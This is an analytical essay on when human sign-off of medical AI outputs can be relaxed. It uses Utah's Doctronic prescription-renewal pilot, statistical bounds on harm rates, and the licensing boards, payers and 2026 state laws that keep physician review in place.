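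Selective referral goes further by sending a person only the outputs the system marks as uncertain and accepting the rest without review. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 8 of them are among the 100 it marks as uncertain. If the reviewer from the earlier example checked everything, the total would rise to almost 26 errors. The system's error rate on the uncertain outputs is 8%, well above the break-even rate of 4.8%, so checking only those would help. The reviewer would catch about three errors and add about two, leaving between 8 and 9. The AITIC trial used this approach for low-risk mammograms, and Rajpurkar has proposed something similar for radiology in general, in which clinicians see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

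Selective referral works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which a hospital would have to test on its own patients. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI combinations did better relative to the stronger partner when the two divided the work, such as by handling different subtasks, though they caution that this link may not be causal. A rule that requires a signature on every output prevents this division of work, even where the reviewer helps on hard cases but does harm on easy ones.

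## How much track record would justify dropping the review

Before a hospital or regulator stops reviewing some of a system's outputs, it should have a record showing that the system causes harm less often than a stated limit, among the people who will use it and with the software version they will get. Someone also has to define harm. For a prescription renewal, it might mean a hospital admission that a correct decision would have prevented. Decisions that a doctor merely disagrees with are much more common and much less serious.

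### The rule of three

A system that has handled 250 cases without harming anyone could still harm one person in 100. Suppose its true harm rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without harm is

(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

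(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n independent cases with no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n.

| Cases without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
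| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that. Whether a bound is low enough depends on the harm and how many people are exposed to it. A 1.2% error rate might be tolerable in sorting invoices, but a 1.2% harm rate in a service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would mean 12,000 injured patients.

The rule applies only if nobody has come to harm. After one harmful case the 3 becomes about 4.7, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need roughly 47,000 cases. After two it becomes about 6.3, and the same limit would need roughly 63,000.

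Independence is also a strong assumption. A patient who renews three drugs in one evening provides fewer than three independent cases, because a mistake about that patient's health could affect all three. Software can also have a fault that affects only a particular kind of patient, and 30,000 clean cases don't show that it is safe for a group they barely included.

### Choosing a margin

Existing practice also causes some harm, so a regulator may prefer a non-inferiority trial that compares the system with that practice. MASAI was such a trial, and its margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers.

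A margin of this kind is hard to use when harm is rare. Suppose serious harm follows 1 in 1,000 ordinary renewals and the AI is in fact equally safe. With conventional statistical settings (a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe), each group in the trial needs about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

patients, where p is the harm rate and d is the margin, expressed as a difference between the two rates. A 20% margin makes d 0.0002, and the trial needs about 392,000 patients in each group. If the researchers were willing to let the harm rate double, d would be 0.001 and they would need only about 15,700. A wide margin is therefore tempting for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

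One way to set the margin of extra harm allowed without review is to start from how much harm the review prevents now. If physicians prevent one serious harm per 1,000 renewals, a margin of one per 1,000 would let the system pass even if dropping the review lost that whole benefit. The margin should be a fraction of the benefit, unless patients get something in return, such as fewer missed doses. A policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but only among patients who would otherwise have run out, and nobody knows how many of the service's users would have.

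A regulator that answers to the public should set the margin, after consulting patients, who are harmed by both bad renewals and late ones. The developer and the profession whose work is at stake should advise but not decide, because the developer gains from a wide margin and the profession gains from one so narrow that no trial could meet it. The regulator should publish the margin before any results arrive, in terms people can judge, such as one additional serious harm per 10,000 renewals.

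### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah's prescription renewal pilot shows how far a real test can be from these standards, even when officials have thought about safety. The state signed its contract with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Each renewal costs $4, which the company says pays for checking the patient's identity and retrieving records, according to Medical Economics (2026). A request goes through four steps:

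1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that the database it uses is connected to about 95% of pharmacies.
3. The system asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
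4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

In phase one of the pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal afterwards, and in phase three they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. Phase one covers the first 250 and phase two the next 1,000, but published accounts differ on what those numbers refer to. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines and Medical Economics 250 decisions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* mentions 250 refills in total.

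The contract itself, which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), uses a count of patients across the whole programme. Some of the confusion may come from Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, which the Utah Department of Commerce describes as using a count of requests.

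In practice, 250 seems to be a minimum. Doctronic had received 2,317 requests by the end of September, yet the pilot was still in phase one in November. In April, the state told its medical licensing board, which wanted the pilot suspended, that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can begin (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026)). Officials may instead be counting by drug class, in which case some classes may not have reached 250.

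What a clean record would show depends heavily on how renewals are counted. The contract's list divides the drugs into nine classes. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, spread evenly across the classes, each class would have about 28 renewals, and the upper bound on its harm rate would be around 10%. With 250 renewals in every class, the bound would be 1.2%. A combined figure could be badly misleading because the risks differ so much between classes. A poor decision about an allergy tablet seldom matters much, while one about a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed. The state's AI office recognised this in its May memo, which proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring questions about bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that prevent clots.

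The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully. But it sets no minimum agreement rate or maximum harm rate for moving from one phase to the next. Officials therefore have to judge "consistent safety" after seeing the results, when a company and its critics are least likely to agree on a standard.

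### Results of the pilot

In May, Utah published data from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They judged 69% of the escalations warranted and the rest overcautious.

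Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference: when the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one looked at it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found it appropriate. For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
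| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician found this warranted | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician found this overcautious | 87 |

Both figures are accurate, but the 91% measures how often one physician reviewing every recommendation would have approved it, while the 97% measures how often at least one of two physicians would. The second opinion could only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved. If the second physician had also checked the 655 that the first had approved, they might have objected to some of those too.

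A rate of 91% may be close to the best any system could achieve, since physicians often disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than 100%, and it favours the system.

The next figures came out in October, when the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. Two physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals.

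The AI thus completed less than 26% of requests, although in May it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Perhaps many patients asked for a drug that was not on the list or abandoned the identity check, and the May percentages excluded them. Or the AI might have begun to escalate far more often, in which case it would be doing much less of the physicians' work than the May figures implied. The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

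Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even with 600 completed renewals, a clean record would give an upper bound on the rate of harm of 3/600, or one patient in every 200, and the actual number of renewals was lower. The 13 disputed cases would be about 2.2% of 600, close to the 3% that neither physician had approved in May. None was an injury, and an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements up to that point as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But those 13 cases are the pilot's best evidence that the review is still useful. In phase three, reviewers sampling 5–10% of renewals would have expected to see about one of them, and only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

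The pilot is also far too small to establish a low harm rate. At its present pace of fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, reaching 3,000 would take nearly four years, and reaching 30,000 would take more than 37 years. The contract lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. If the service grew to 1,000 completed renewals a day, it would reach 30,000 in a month, but those renewals would still not show what happens without physicians.

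### Why a supervised record can mislead

Physicians in the pilot have so far checked the AI's recommendations before they take effect. A record produced under such supervision can make a system look safer than it would be alone.

A reviewer who stops a dangerous renewal also keeps the injury out of the data. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous recommendation once in every 200 renewals, each of which would injure the patient, and physicians catch 90% of them. One renewal in 2,000 would then injure a patient. At that rate, 600 renewals would have a 74% chance of causing no injuries, even though the same 600 without review would injure three people on average. An evaluator can partly correct for this by recording each recommendation before the physician changes it and estimating what harm it would have caused. Utah does something similar by having disagreements scored for risk.

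That works only for mistakes the reviewers notice. If they hurry or defer to the machine, agreement rises and the record looks better. The physicians behind the May figures also worked with Doctronic. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by Michelle Mello, noted that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians, and in October it announced new clinical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

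Even careful reviewers may miss the same problems as the system. According to Fierce Healthcare, they judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that nothing in the public materials shows that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. A patient who takes metformin for diabetes may not know that their kidneys have started to fail. A recent blood test would show the problem, but if the AI can't see the test, it may find nothing wrong in the patient's answers. The physician may then read the same answers and agree, and the case would count as a success.

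In its memo, the AI office acknowledges the gap and recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment. The office decided against making either compulsory, partly because ordinary renewals often involve little checking too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The office also argues that the drug list excludes medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and a heart failure drug that both need blood tests to be used safely, as Nonalgorithmic notes. In the same memo, the office proposes compulsory blood tests for chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.

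Agreement with a physician is a poor substitute for knowing what happened to the patient. Some side effects take months to appear. Mello's article also warns that patients may stop having the appointments that expiring prescriptions prompt. If nobody notices a patient's rising blood pressure as a result, comparing decisions would not detect the problem, because the renewal itself may still have been correct.

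Escalation also limits the track record, because the system passes on difficult cases and its record covers only the ones it kept. This is fine as long as it keeps escalating the same kinds of cases, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it approved all the cases that physicians considered overcautious escalations, there would be about 807 renewals per 1,000 cases instead of 720, and one in nine would be of a kind it had previously escalated. The existing record doesn't show whether the software could pick out those cases without also approving some of the 193 that needed a doctor.

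Any other significant update raises the same difficulty. Under the contract, Doctronic is expected to update its safety settings and feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but it does not have to restart the count after a change. Restarting it after every small correction would discourage the company from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new version on stored cases and restart the count if its decisions differ materially from the old version's. But stored cases can only partly test a system that interviews patients, because they contain answers to the old version's questions and the new version might ask different ones.

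The mix of users may also change. The AI office concedes that its evidence has an unknown "self-selection bias", since people who choose to try a new online service may be healthier, or better at describing their symptoms, than those who would use it once it became routine.

### The evidence trap

The best evidence of whether a system is safe without review would come from using it without review. The sign-off rule forbids that, so the track record covers only supervised use, and opponents of change can correctly say that nobody has shown the system to be safe alone. The rule can therefore survive long after the review has stopped being useful, even if everyone acts in good faith.

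Utah has partly avoided this problem by waiving its rules, but it has reappeared inside the pilot. The AI office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits because most outcomes will be measured in later phases, which begin once safety is further established. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Four months later, physicians were still authorising every request.

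The existing review faces no comparable test. Nobody has to produce 30,000 cases to show that a doctor's approval prevents harm, even though some approvals involve only a glance at a queue. That doesn't make the AI safe, but without evidence about unsupervised use, we can't tell whether the review is essential or useless.

Medicine already avoids a similar problem with new doctors, who train under supervision, pass examinations and then work alone, although none of them has completed 30,000 harmless renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that AI should meet similarly rigorous standards, and Utah's slides include a state-monitored "digital residency" among the models it is considering. Regulators have good reasons to ask more of software. A fault in one system can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.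 A doctor who passes an examination also usually has related skills that it did not test, which is much less safe to assume about an AI model. But if a regulator demands proof of a 1 in 10,000 harm rate before allowing any unsupervised use, no system can qualify, because only unsupervised use can produce that evidence.

### Partial ways out

Researchers can learn a lot without exposing patients to additional risk. The simplest method is silent parallel running, in which the AI makes its decision but nobody treating the patient sees it, as in the second part of Google's mammography study. For renewals, a clinic's own doctors would decide as usual, using the full medical record, while the AI processed the same requests separately. The doctors could not defer to the AI, and if it approved a renewal that a patient's blood tests ruled out, the disagreement would be recorded. The method saves no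 labour while it lasts, but it is generally compatible with a rule that requires a doctor to make the decision.

This is a paired design, like AITIC's, so evaluators can concentrate on the disagreements. If the AI and the doctors disagreed on 900 of 10,000 requests, a panel could examine those 900, plus a random 500 of the agreements. If the panel found no mistakes among the 500, that would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of mistakes that both the AI and the doctors had made. That bound is useful but much looser than 1 in 10,000, and the panel would miss any danger that wasn't recorded.

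Simulated patients can help test for dangers that are rare but well understood. Suppose 1 in 500 real patients has a condition that makes their drug unsafe. Testers would need 1.5 million real requests to see 3,000 of these patients, but they could invent 3,000 instead. If the AI stopped all 3,000 simulated renewals, the upper bound on its miss rate for that danger would be 0.1%. Since only 1 in 500 real patients has the condition, at most 1 in 500,000 requests would lead to a dangerous renewal of this kind. The calculation holds only if real patients answer questions as the invented ones do, and it does not cover dangers the testers failed to think of.

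Existing exceptions to the rule could also provide evidence. Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many drugs, generally for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation, and most states have similar rules. Researchers could compare the health of patients who received these refills with that of patients whose doctors approved a renewal. The two groups would differ in other ways, and pharmacists, not an AI, would have made the refill decisions, but the comparison might give a rough idea of how much harm a prescriber's approval prevents.

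At some point, someone has to let the system act alone. Phase two of the Utah pilot is a cautious way to start, because each renewal takes effect at once and a physician checks it soon afterwards. The record is still partly supervised, since the physician may prevent harm by cancelling a bad prescription after only a few doses. The strength of the record also depends on how many renewals physicians check. The contract requires them to review every renewal, while both Fierce Healthcare articles describe a 10% sample. Finding no bad decisions in 1,000 renewals would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of bad decisions, compared with 3% if physicians checked only 100 of them.

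A randomised trial would provide better evidence. The regulator would pick cases where a mistake is unlikely to do lasting damage, such as 30-day renewals of allergy tablets for patients with no other illnesses. Among patients who consented, a random half would receive their renewals immediately and the others would wait for a physician's approval. Researchers would follow both groups for side effects, emergency visits and gaps in treatment, and would stop the trial if harm in the first group passed a limit set beforehand. Random assignment would make the groups comparable even if the service attracted unusually healthy people, and the trial would measure harm from delays as well as from mistakes.

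Some patients in such a trial might come to harm that a physician would have prevented, so the trial should begin with low-risk drugs and short supplies. The regulator would then have to run a new small trial for each riskier class of drug, because a good result for allergy tablets would not justify releasing blood thinners without review.

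## Who can change a sign-off rule and what holds them back

Someone with legal authority has to act on good evidence before it can change a rule. For most sign-offs, several bodies share that authority, and any one of them can keep a human in the process after the others have stopped requiring one.

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a business forum that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. The Radiology Business article *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read images first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. He asked the other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New York State to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight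 margins, said it would be a "game-changer".

David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the forum that when its AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure probably leaves out cancers that come to light later, since nearly 18 women in every 10,000 in the MASAI trial developed an interval cancer after standard reading by two radiologists.

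Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The AITIC trial gives little support to that prediction for low-risk mammograms, since the AI strategy missed fewer cancers than standard reading. But AITIC tested only mammograms, and Katz was also talking about other X-rays.

### Six layers of authority

If New York's legislature did what Katz wants and let hospitals issue X-ray results that no radiologist had read, five other bodies could still keep hospitals from doing so. Whether each obstacle below applies depends on the state, insurer and hospital.

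| Body | What it controls | How it could still require a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Who may practise medicine | By reserving diagnosis for licensed physicians |
| Licensing board | Professional discipline | By disciplining physicians who leave diagnosis to software |
| Product regulator | The uses for which a company may sell the software | By clearing it only as an aid to a physician |
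| Payer | Which services earn a fee | By paying only for a physician's interpretation |
| Malpractice insurer | Which risks it covers | By excluding results that no physician has read |
| Employer | How its staff work | By hospital policy or a union contract |

The product regulator is an obstacle to ending sign-off on mammograms. Regulators have cleared Transpara, the system used in both MASAI and AITIC, only as an aid to physicians. A New York hospital that let it declare scans normal without a physician would exceed that clearance, and its malpractice insurer could reasonably object.

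Federal clearance does not remove the state's requirements either. In late June, UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared an AI product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), the product may adjust doses only within limits that the patient's clinician has set.

The boundary between state and federal authority is disputed. States oversee medical professionals and the federal government oversees medical technology, but software that renews prescriptions resembles both a professional and a technology. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which would leave it to the states, while some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

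Doctronic got as far as it did because it had dealt with most of the layers. It had Utah's waiver, a signal from the FDA that the agency did not plan to intervene, and malpractice insurance. Patients also pay it directly, so presumably no health insurer had to agree to pay. A hospital that depends on insurers for its income could not do without their agreement so easily.

Even a friendly licensing board may not have the final say on licensing law. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Manatt Health notes that the state is seeking a court order without having to prove that any patient was harmed. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

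Congress could override the states, but this year's main proposal would not do so for sign-off rules. The bipartisan draft, released in June, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Companies therefore have to deal with each state separately. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies faced with 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it".

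### Boards run by the profession

Licensing boards apply many of the rules on who may do professional work, and members of the profession usually control the boards. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the US. The law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members who are practising licence holders in the occupation they regulate. The profession's control is often greater in practice, because seats for outsiders stay empty and some boards do not let outsiders vote.

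A dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina shows what such a board can do. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. In about 2003, mall kiosks and salons began to whiten teeth for much less than dentists charged. Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, the opinion of a unanimous Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes what followed:

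1. Dentists complained to the board. Many of them earned money from whitening, and their complaints often mentioned the kiosks' low prices but rarely any harm to customers.
2. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling 29 providers and manufacturers to stop. From 2007 it sent such letters on the strength of a complaint, without investigating.
3. It also sent 11 letters to mall operators, asking them not to rent space to the kiosks.
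4. Many providers closed, partly because some believed the letters had the force of law. They did not. The board could ask a court for an injunction or refer a case to a prosecutor, but it had no power to order anyone to stop.

The FTC, which enforces US competition law, ruled in 2011 that the board had illegally excluded its members' competitors. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the American Dental Association (2014) and the American Medical Association filed a brief supporting the board. The court ruled 6–3 against the board in February 2015. The law firm Mintz (2015) explains that a state board made up of market competitors is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Allensworth found that few states actively supervised their boards.

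Under the decision, an unsupervised board that sent threatening letters to an AI company could face an antitrust claim, but legislatures can still reserve work for a profession by statute. The FTC did not object to the dental board enforcing the state's dental law in court. A company that wants to offer X-ray readings without a radiologist would therefore still need the legislature to change any statute that forbids it.

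Boards can also be slow to accept technology for reasons other than greed. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth described a hearing before Tennessee's board for alarm installers. A programmer was selling schools and hospitals an AI system that recognised the faces of people who should not be on the premises. The board decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm to need a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and his competitors caught up in the meantime. Allensworth's explanation is that board members know their profession very well but are not experts in the effects of regulation. If she is right, removing members' financial interest in a decision would not be enough to speed it up.

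### Blame for relaxing a rule

An official who relaxes a sign-off rule can expect blame if someone then comes to harm, but is unlikely to hear about the harm caused by keeping it. If an AI system renews a drug that injures a patient, that patient is identifiable, has a medical record and may hire a lawyer. But when a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment and then has a stroke, nobody is likely to trace the stroke to a licensing rule.

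No published study seems to have measured this effect for sign-off rules, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose the public blames officials for nine in ten of the injuries that result from relaxing a rule, but for only one in 20 of those that result from keeping it. An official who cared only about avoiding blame would not relax the rule unless doing so prevented more than

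0.9 / 0.05 = 18

injuries for each one it caused. Few officials are that cynical, but even a much weaker version of this incentive would delay changes that do more good than harm.

Supporters of change therefore try to draw attention to the harm caused by the existing rule. Doctronic's founders argued in April that "the status quo is the biggest risk", in a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They quantified the harm by citing the estimate of 125,000 deaths a year linked to missed medication, though faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

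The harm from restricting telemedicine suddenly became visible during Covid. Allensworth told Marketplace that licensing boards had long resisted telemedicine in various ways, but that the pandemic created so much demand for remote care that they could no longer argue it was unsafe. The change is consistent with officials responding to visible harm, but self-interest would explain it equally well, because doctors with empty waiting rooms also needed the income from remote appointments.

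Utah's legislature may have reduced the problem in 2024 by creating an office with a mandate to waive rules and test AI, because such an office risks criticism if it tests nothing. But its officials still benefit from a physician's sign-off. When the state's medical board called for the Doctronic pilot to stop, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the programme was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal. Officials will no longer be able to say this once they let the system renew prescriptions by itself.

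### Payment for a licensed person's act

Insurers can preserve a sign-off by paying for it. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $30 for a physician's reading of an X-ray and nothing for a reading by AI, and the physician costs the hospital $20 per reading. The hospital would lose $10 per X-ray by dropping the physician, so it would have a financial reason to keep the sign-off even if it never changed a result.

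US insurers identify the services they pay for by code. As of January 2026, Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people, had 26 codes for clinical AI in its physician fee schedule, according to Manatt Health. Only three were permanent, and the rest were temporary codes used mainly to track how much clinicians use the tools. Legislatures can also block payment directly. A new Colorado law forbids insurers to pay for psychotherapy by an AI system, which makes such therapy hard to sell even if a licensing board does not object.

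Payment can also give providers a reason to remove the physician. A Medicare programme called ACCESS, which began in July, pays no more than $180 to $360 per patient per year for managing chronic illness, whether a person or software does the work. Manatt Health expects the organisations taking part to rely heavily on AI, because the rates are far below what similar services charge now. An organisation paid a fixed annual amount keeps whatever it saves by removing the physician, whereas the hospital in the X-ray example loses money by doing so.

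### Jobs and professional associations

Unions are open about supporting human-review rules partly to protect jobs. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an essay on US legislation, writes that unions and labour advocates see such rules as a vital protection for workers who might lose their jobs. Unions did not write many of these bills. They usually support them alongside professional associations, consumer groups and other organisations, so the bills' supporters have a mixture of motives.

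The bills differ in how much work they protect. Some require only human "involvement", which a quick glance might satisfy. Others give workers the right to override the system. A California bill, for example, would give staff in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to do so. An earlier version would also have stopped employers from using performance targets that press workers to accept the AI's recommendation. The strongest bills list tasks that AI may not do. The list in one Illinois bill includes nursing assessments, care plans and decisions to discharge a patient. These bills protect jobs most directly, but they are also the least adaptable if AI becomes better at one of the listed tasks.

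The history of licensing suggests that professional lobbying works. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the adoption of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Across nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the probability of state regulation within five years by more than 20 percentage points. National associations had no such effect, perhaps because state legislatures pass most of these laws.

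Occupations in which immigration had brought in more competing workers were also more likely to become regulated. AI adds competing work too, so professions may respond in the same way, although nobody has yet tested this. Licensing laws tend to last, whatever the reason for them. States eventually replaced more than half of the milder policies in the data, such as voluntary certification, with licensing, and they seldom repealed licensing.

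### Vendors and hospitals

AI companies might seem the natural opponents of sign-off rules, but many have reasons to want a human reviewer, even one who does very little. In Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, the title refers to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is. The paper gives two European examples of how a nominal reviewer can have legal value:

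- Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a reviewer may be able to avoid them.
- A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies would have had a reason to describe their products that way without explaining what the human did.

US law offers a similar benefit. A developer whose system gives bad advice can argue that the clinician caused the injury by failing to override it. A California bill, AB 2575, would have ruled out that defence. Legislators in various states introduced about 20 bills on AI liability this year, and none had passed by the time Manatt Health published its summer update.

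Hospitals have more divided interests because they pay the reviewer. Suppose a radiologist's reading costs $20, and one in every 50,000 scans without a reading leads to a successful claim for $500,000. Claims then cost $10 per scan, so a hospital that has to pay them saves $10 per scan by doing without the radiologist. If the rate is one in 10,000, claims cost $50 per scan. The hospital is then $30 per scan better off keeping the radiologist, even one who never corrects an error, provided the radiologist's own insurer would pay those claims. So a hospital chief may sincerely support Katz's proposal at one level of risk and oppose it at another, even if radiologists help patients equally in both cases.

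### What state legislatures did in 2026

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states, according to Manatt Health figures reported by Tanner. Most of these laws have little to do with sign-off. Twelve, for example, regulate chatbots, usually by requiring them to disclose that they are not human.

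Most of the laws that do concern sign-off extend it. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota stopped insurers from refusing coverage on the basis of AI alone. Colorado and Maine now require a licensed professional to review any treatment plan that AI produces for a therapy client. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have reduced sign-off by creating a licence for AI medical services, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them. Only about 12% of this year's health AI bills had become law by July, so these two failures are weak evidence of organised resistance.

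California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took decisions on both sides at the end of September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) compares four of them:

| Bill | Main provisions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, and AI may not independently perform functions reserved for them | Signed |
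| SB 503 | Developers and users of clinical AI must look for biased effects and reduce them | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Protection from retaliation for clinicians who override AI, and limits on developers' liability defence | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | A licensed professional must interpret the results of AI mental health screening | Vetoed |

When Newsom vetoed AB 2575, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He did not mention the liability provision. He rejected SB 903 as too broad, partly because it would have required professionals to approve routine screening results directly. He was therefore willing to reserve clinical judgement for humans in general, but not to require a signature on every minor output.

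The two signed laws take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1979 would probably prevent a California hospital from adopting Katz's plan if state law reserves the reading of X-rays for physicians. SB 503 may make human review more useful by requiring developers to tell hospitals how they evaluated a system and what its limitations are. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* notes that developers are generally unwilling to disclose this information. A reviewer who knows where a system tends to fail is more likely to catch its errors. But without AB 2575, a clinician who catches an error gains no new protection against an employer who objects to the interruption.

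### Protecting patients or protecting income

The dispute in Utah is a good test of whether a licensing board that resists AI is defending its members' income, as critics of licensing often assume. In a letter on 20 April signed by eight physicians and three physician assistants, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They argued that each prescription renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects and new drug interactions and to decide whether the dose is still right, and that without these checks patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only once the service was running. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news.

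The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that many of their suggestions had led to changes. It denied having any financial interest in the result and criticised the board for preparing the letter outside a public meeting. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board could not have stopped the pilot even if all 14 members had signed. But the state invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

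If a board were protecting income, one would expect it to act on complaints about prices, offer little evidence of danger and seek to exclude competitors for good. A board protecting patients should be able to describe a specific danger, accept safeguards that address it and attract support from people with nothing to gain. The dental board and the Utah board look quite different on these points:

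| Evidence | North Carolina dental board | Utah medical board |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it to act | Dentists' complaints, many of which mentioned low prices | The launch of the pilot |
| Danger it described | Theoretical risks, with no clinical evidence | Missed side effects, interactions and outdated treatment |
| Reported injuries | Four over several years | None |
| What it wanted | Non-dentists to stop whitening teeth | Suspension pending further discussion |
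| Outside support | The board's own consumer member took no part | A consumer group |

The dental board's conduct fits the income explanation much better. Rosch noted that people had used the whitening products more than a million times over 20 years, and the board's own economic expert conceded that excluding the kiosks would tend to raise prices. Rosch also doubted that four anecdotal reports of injury could justify the exclusion.

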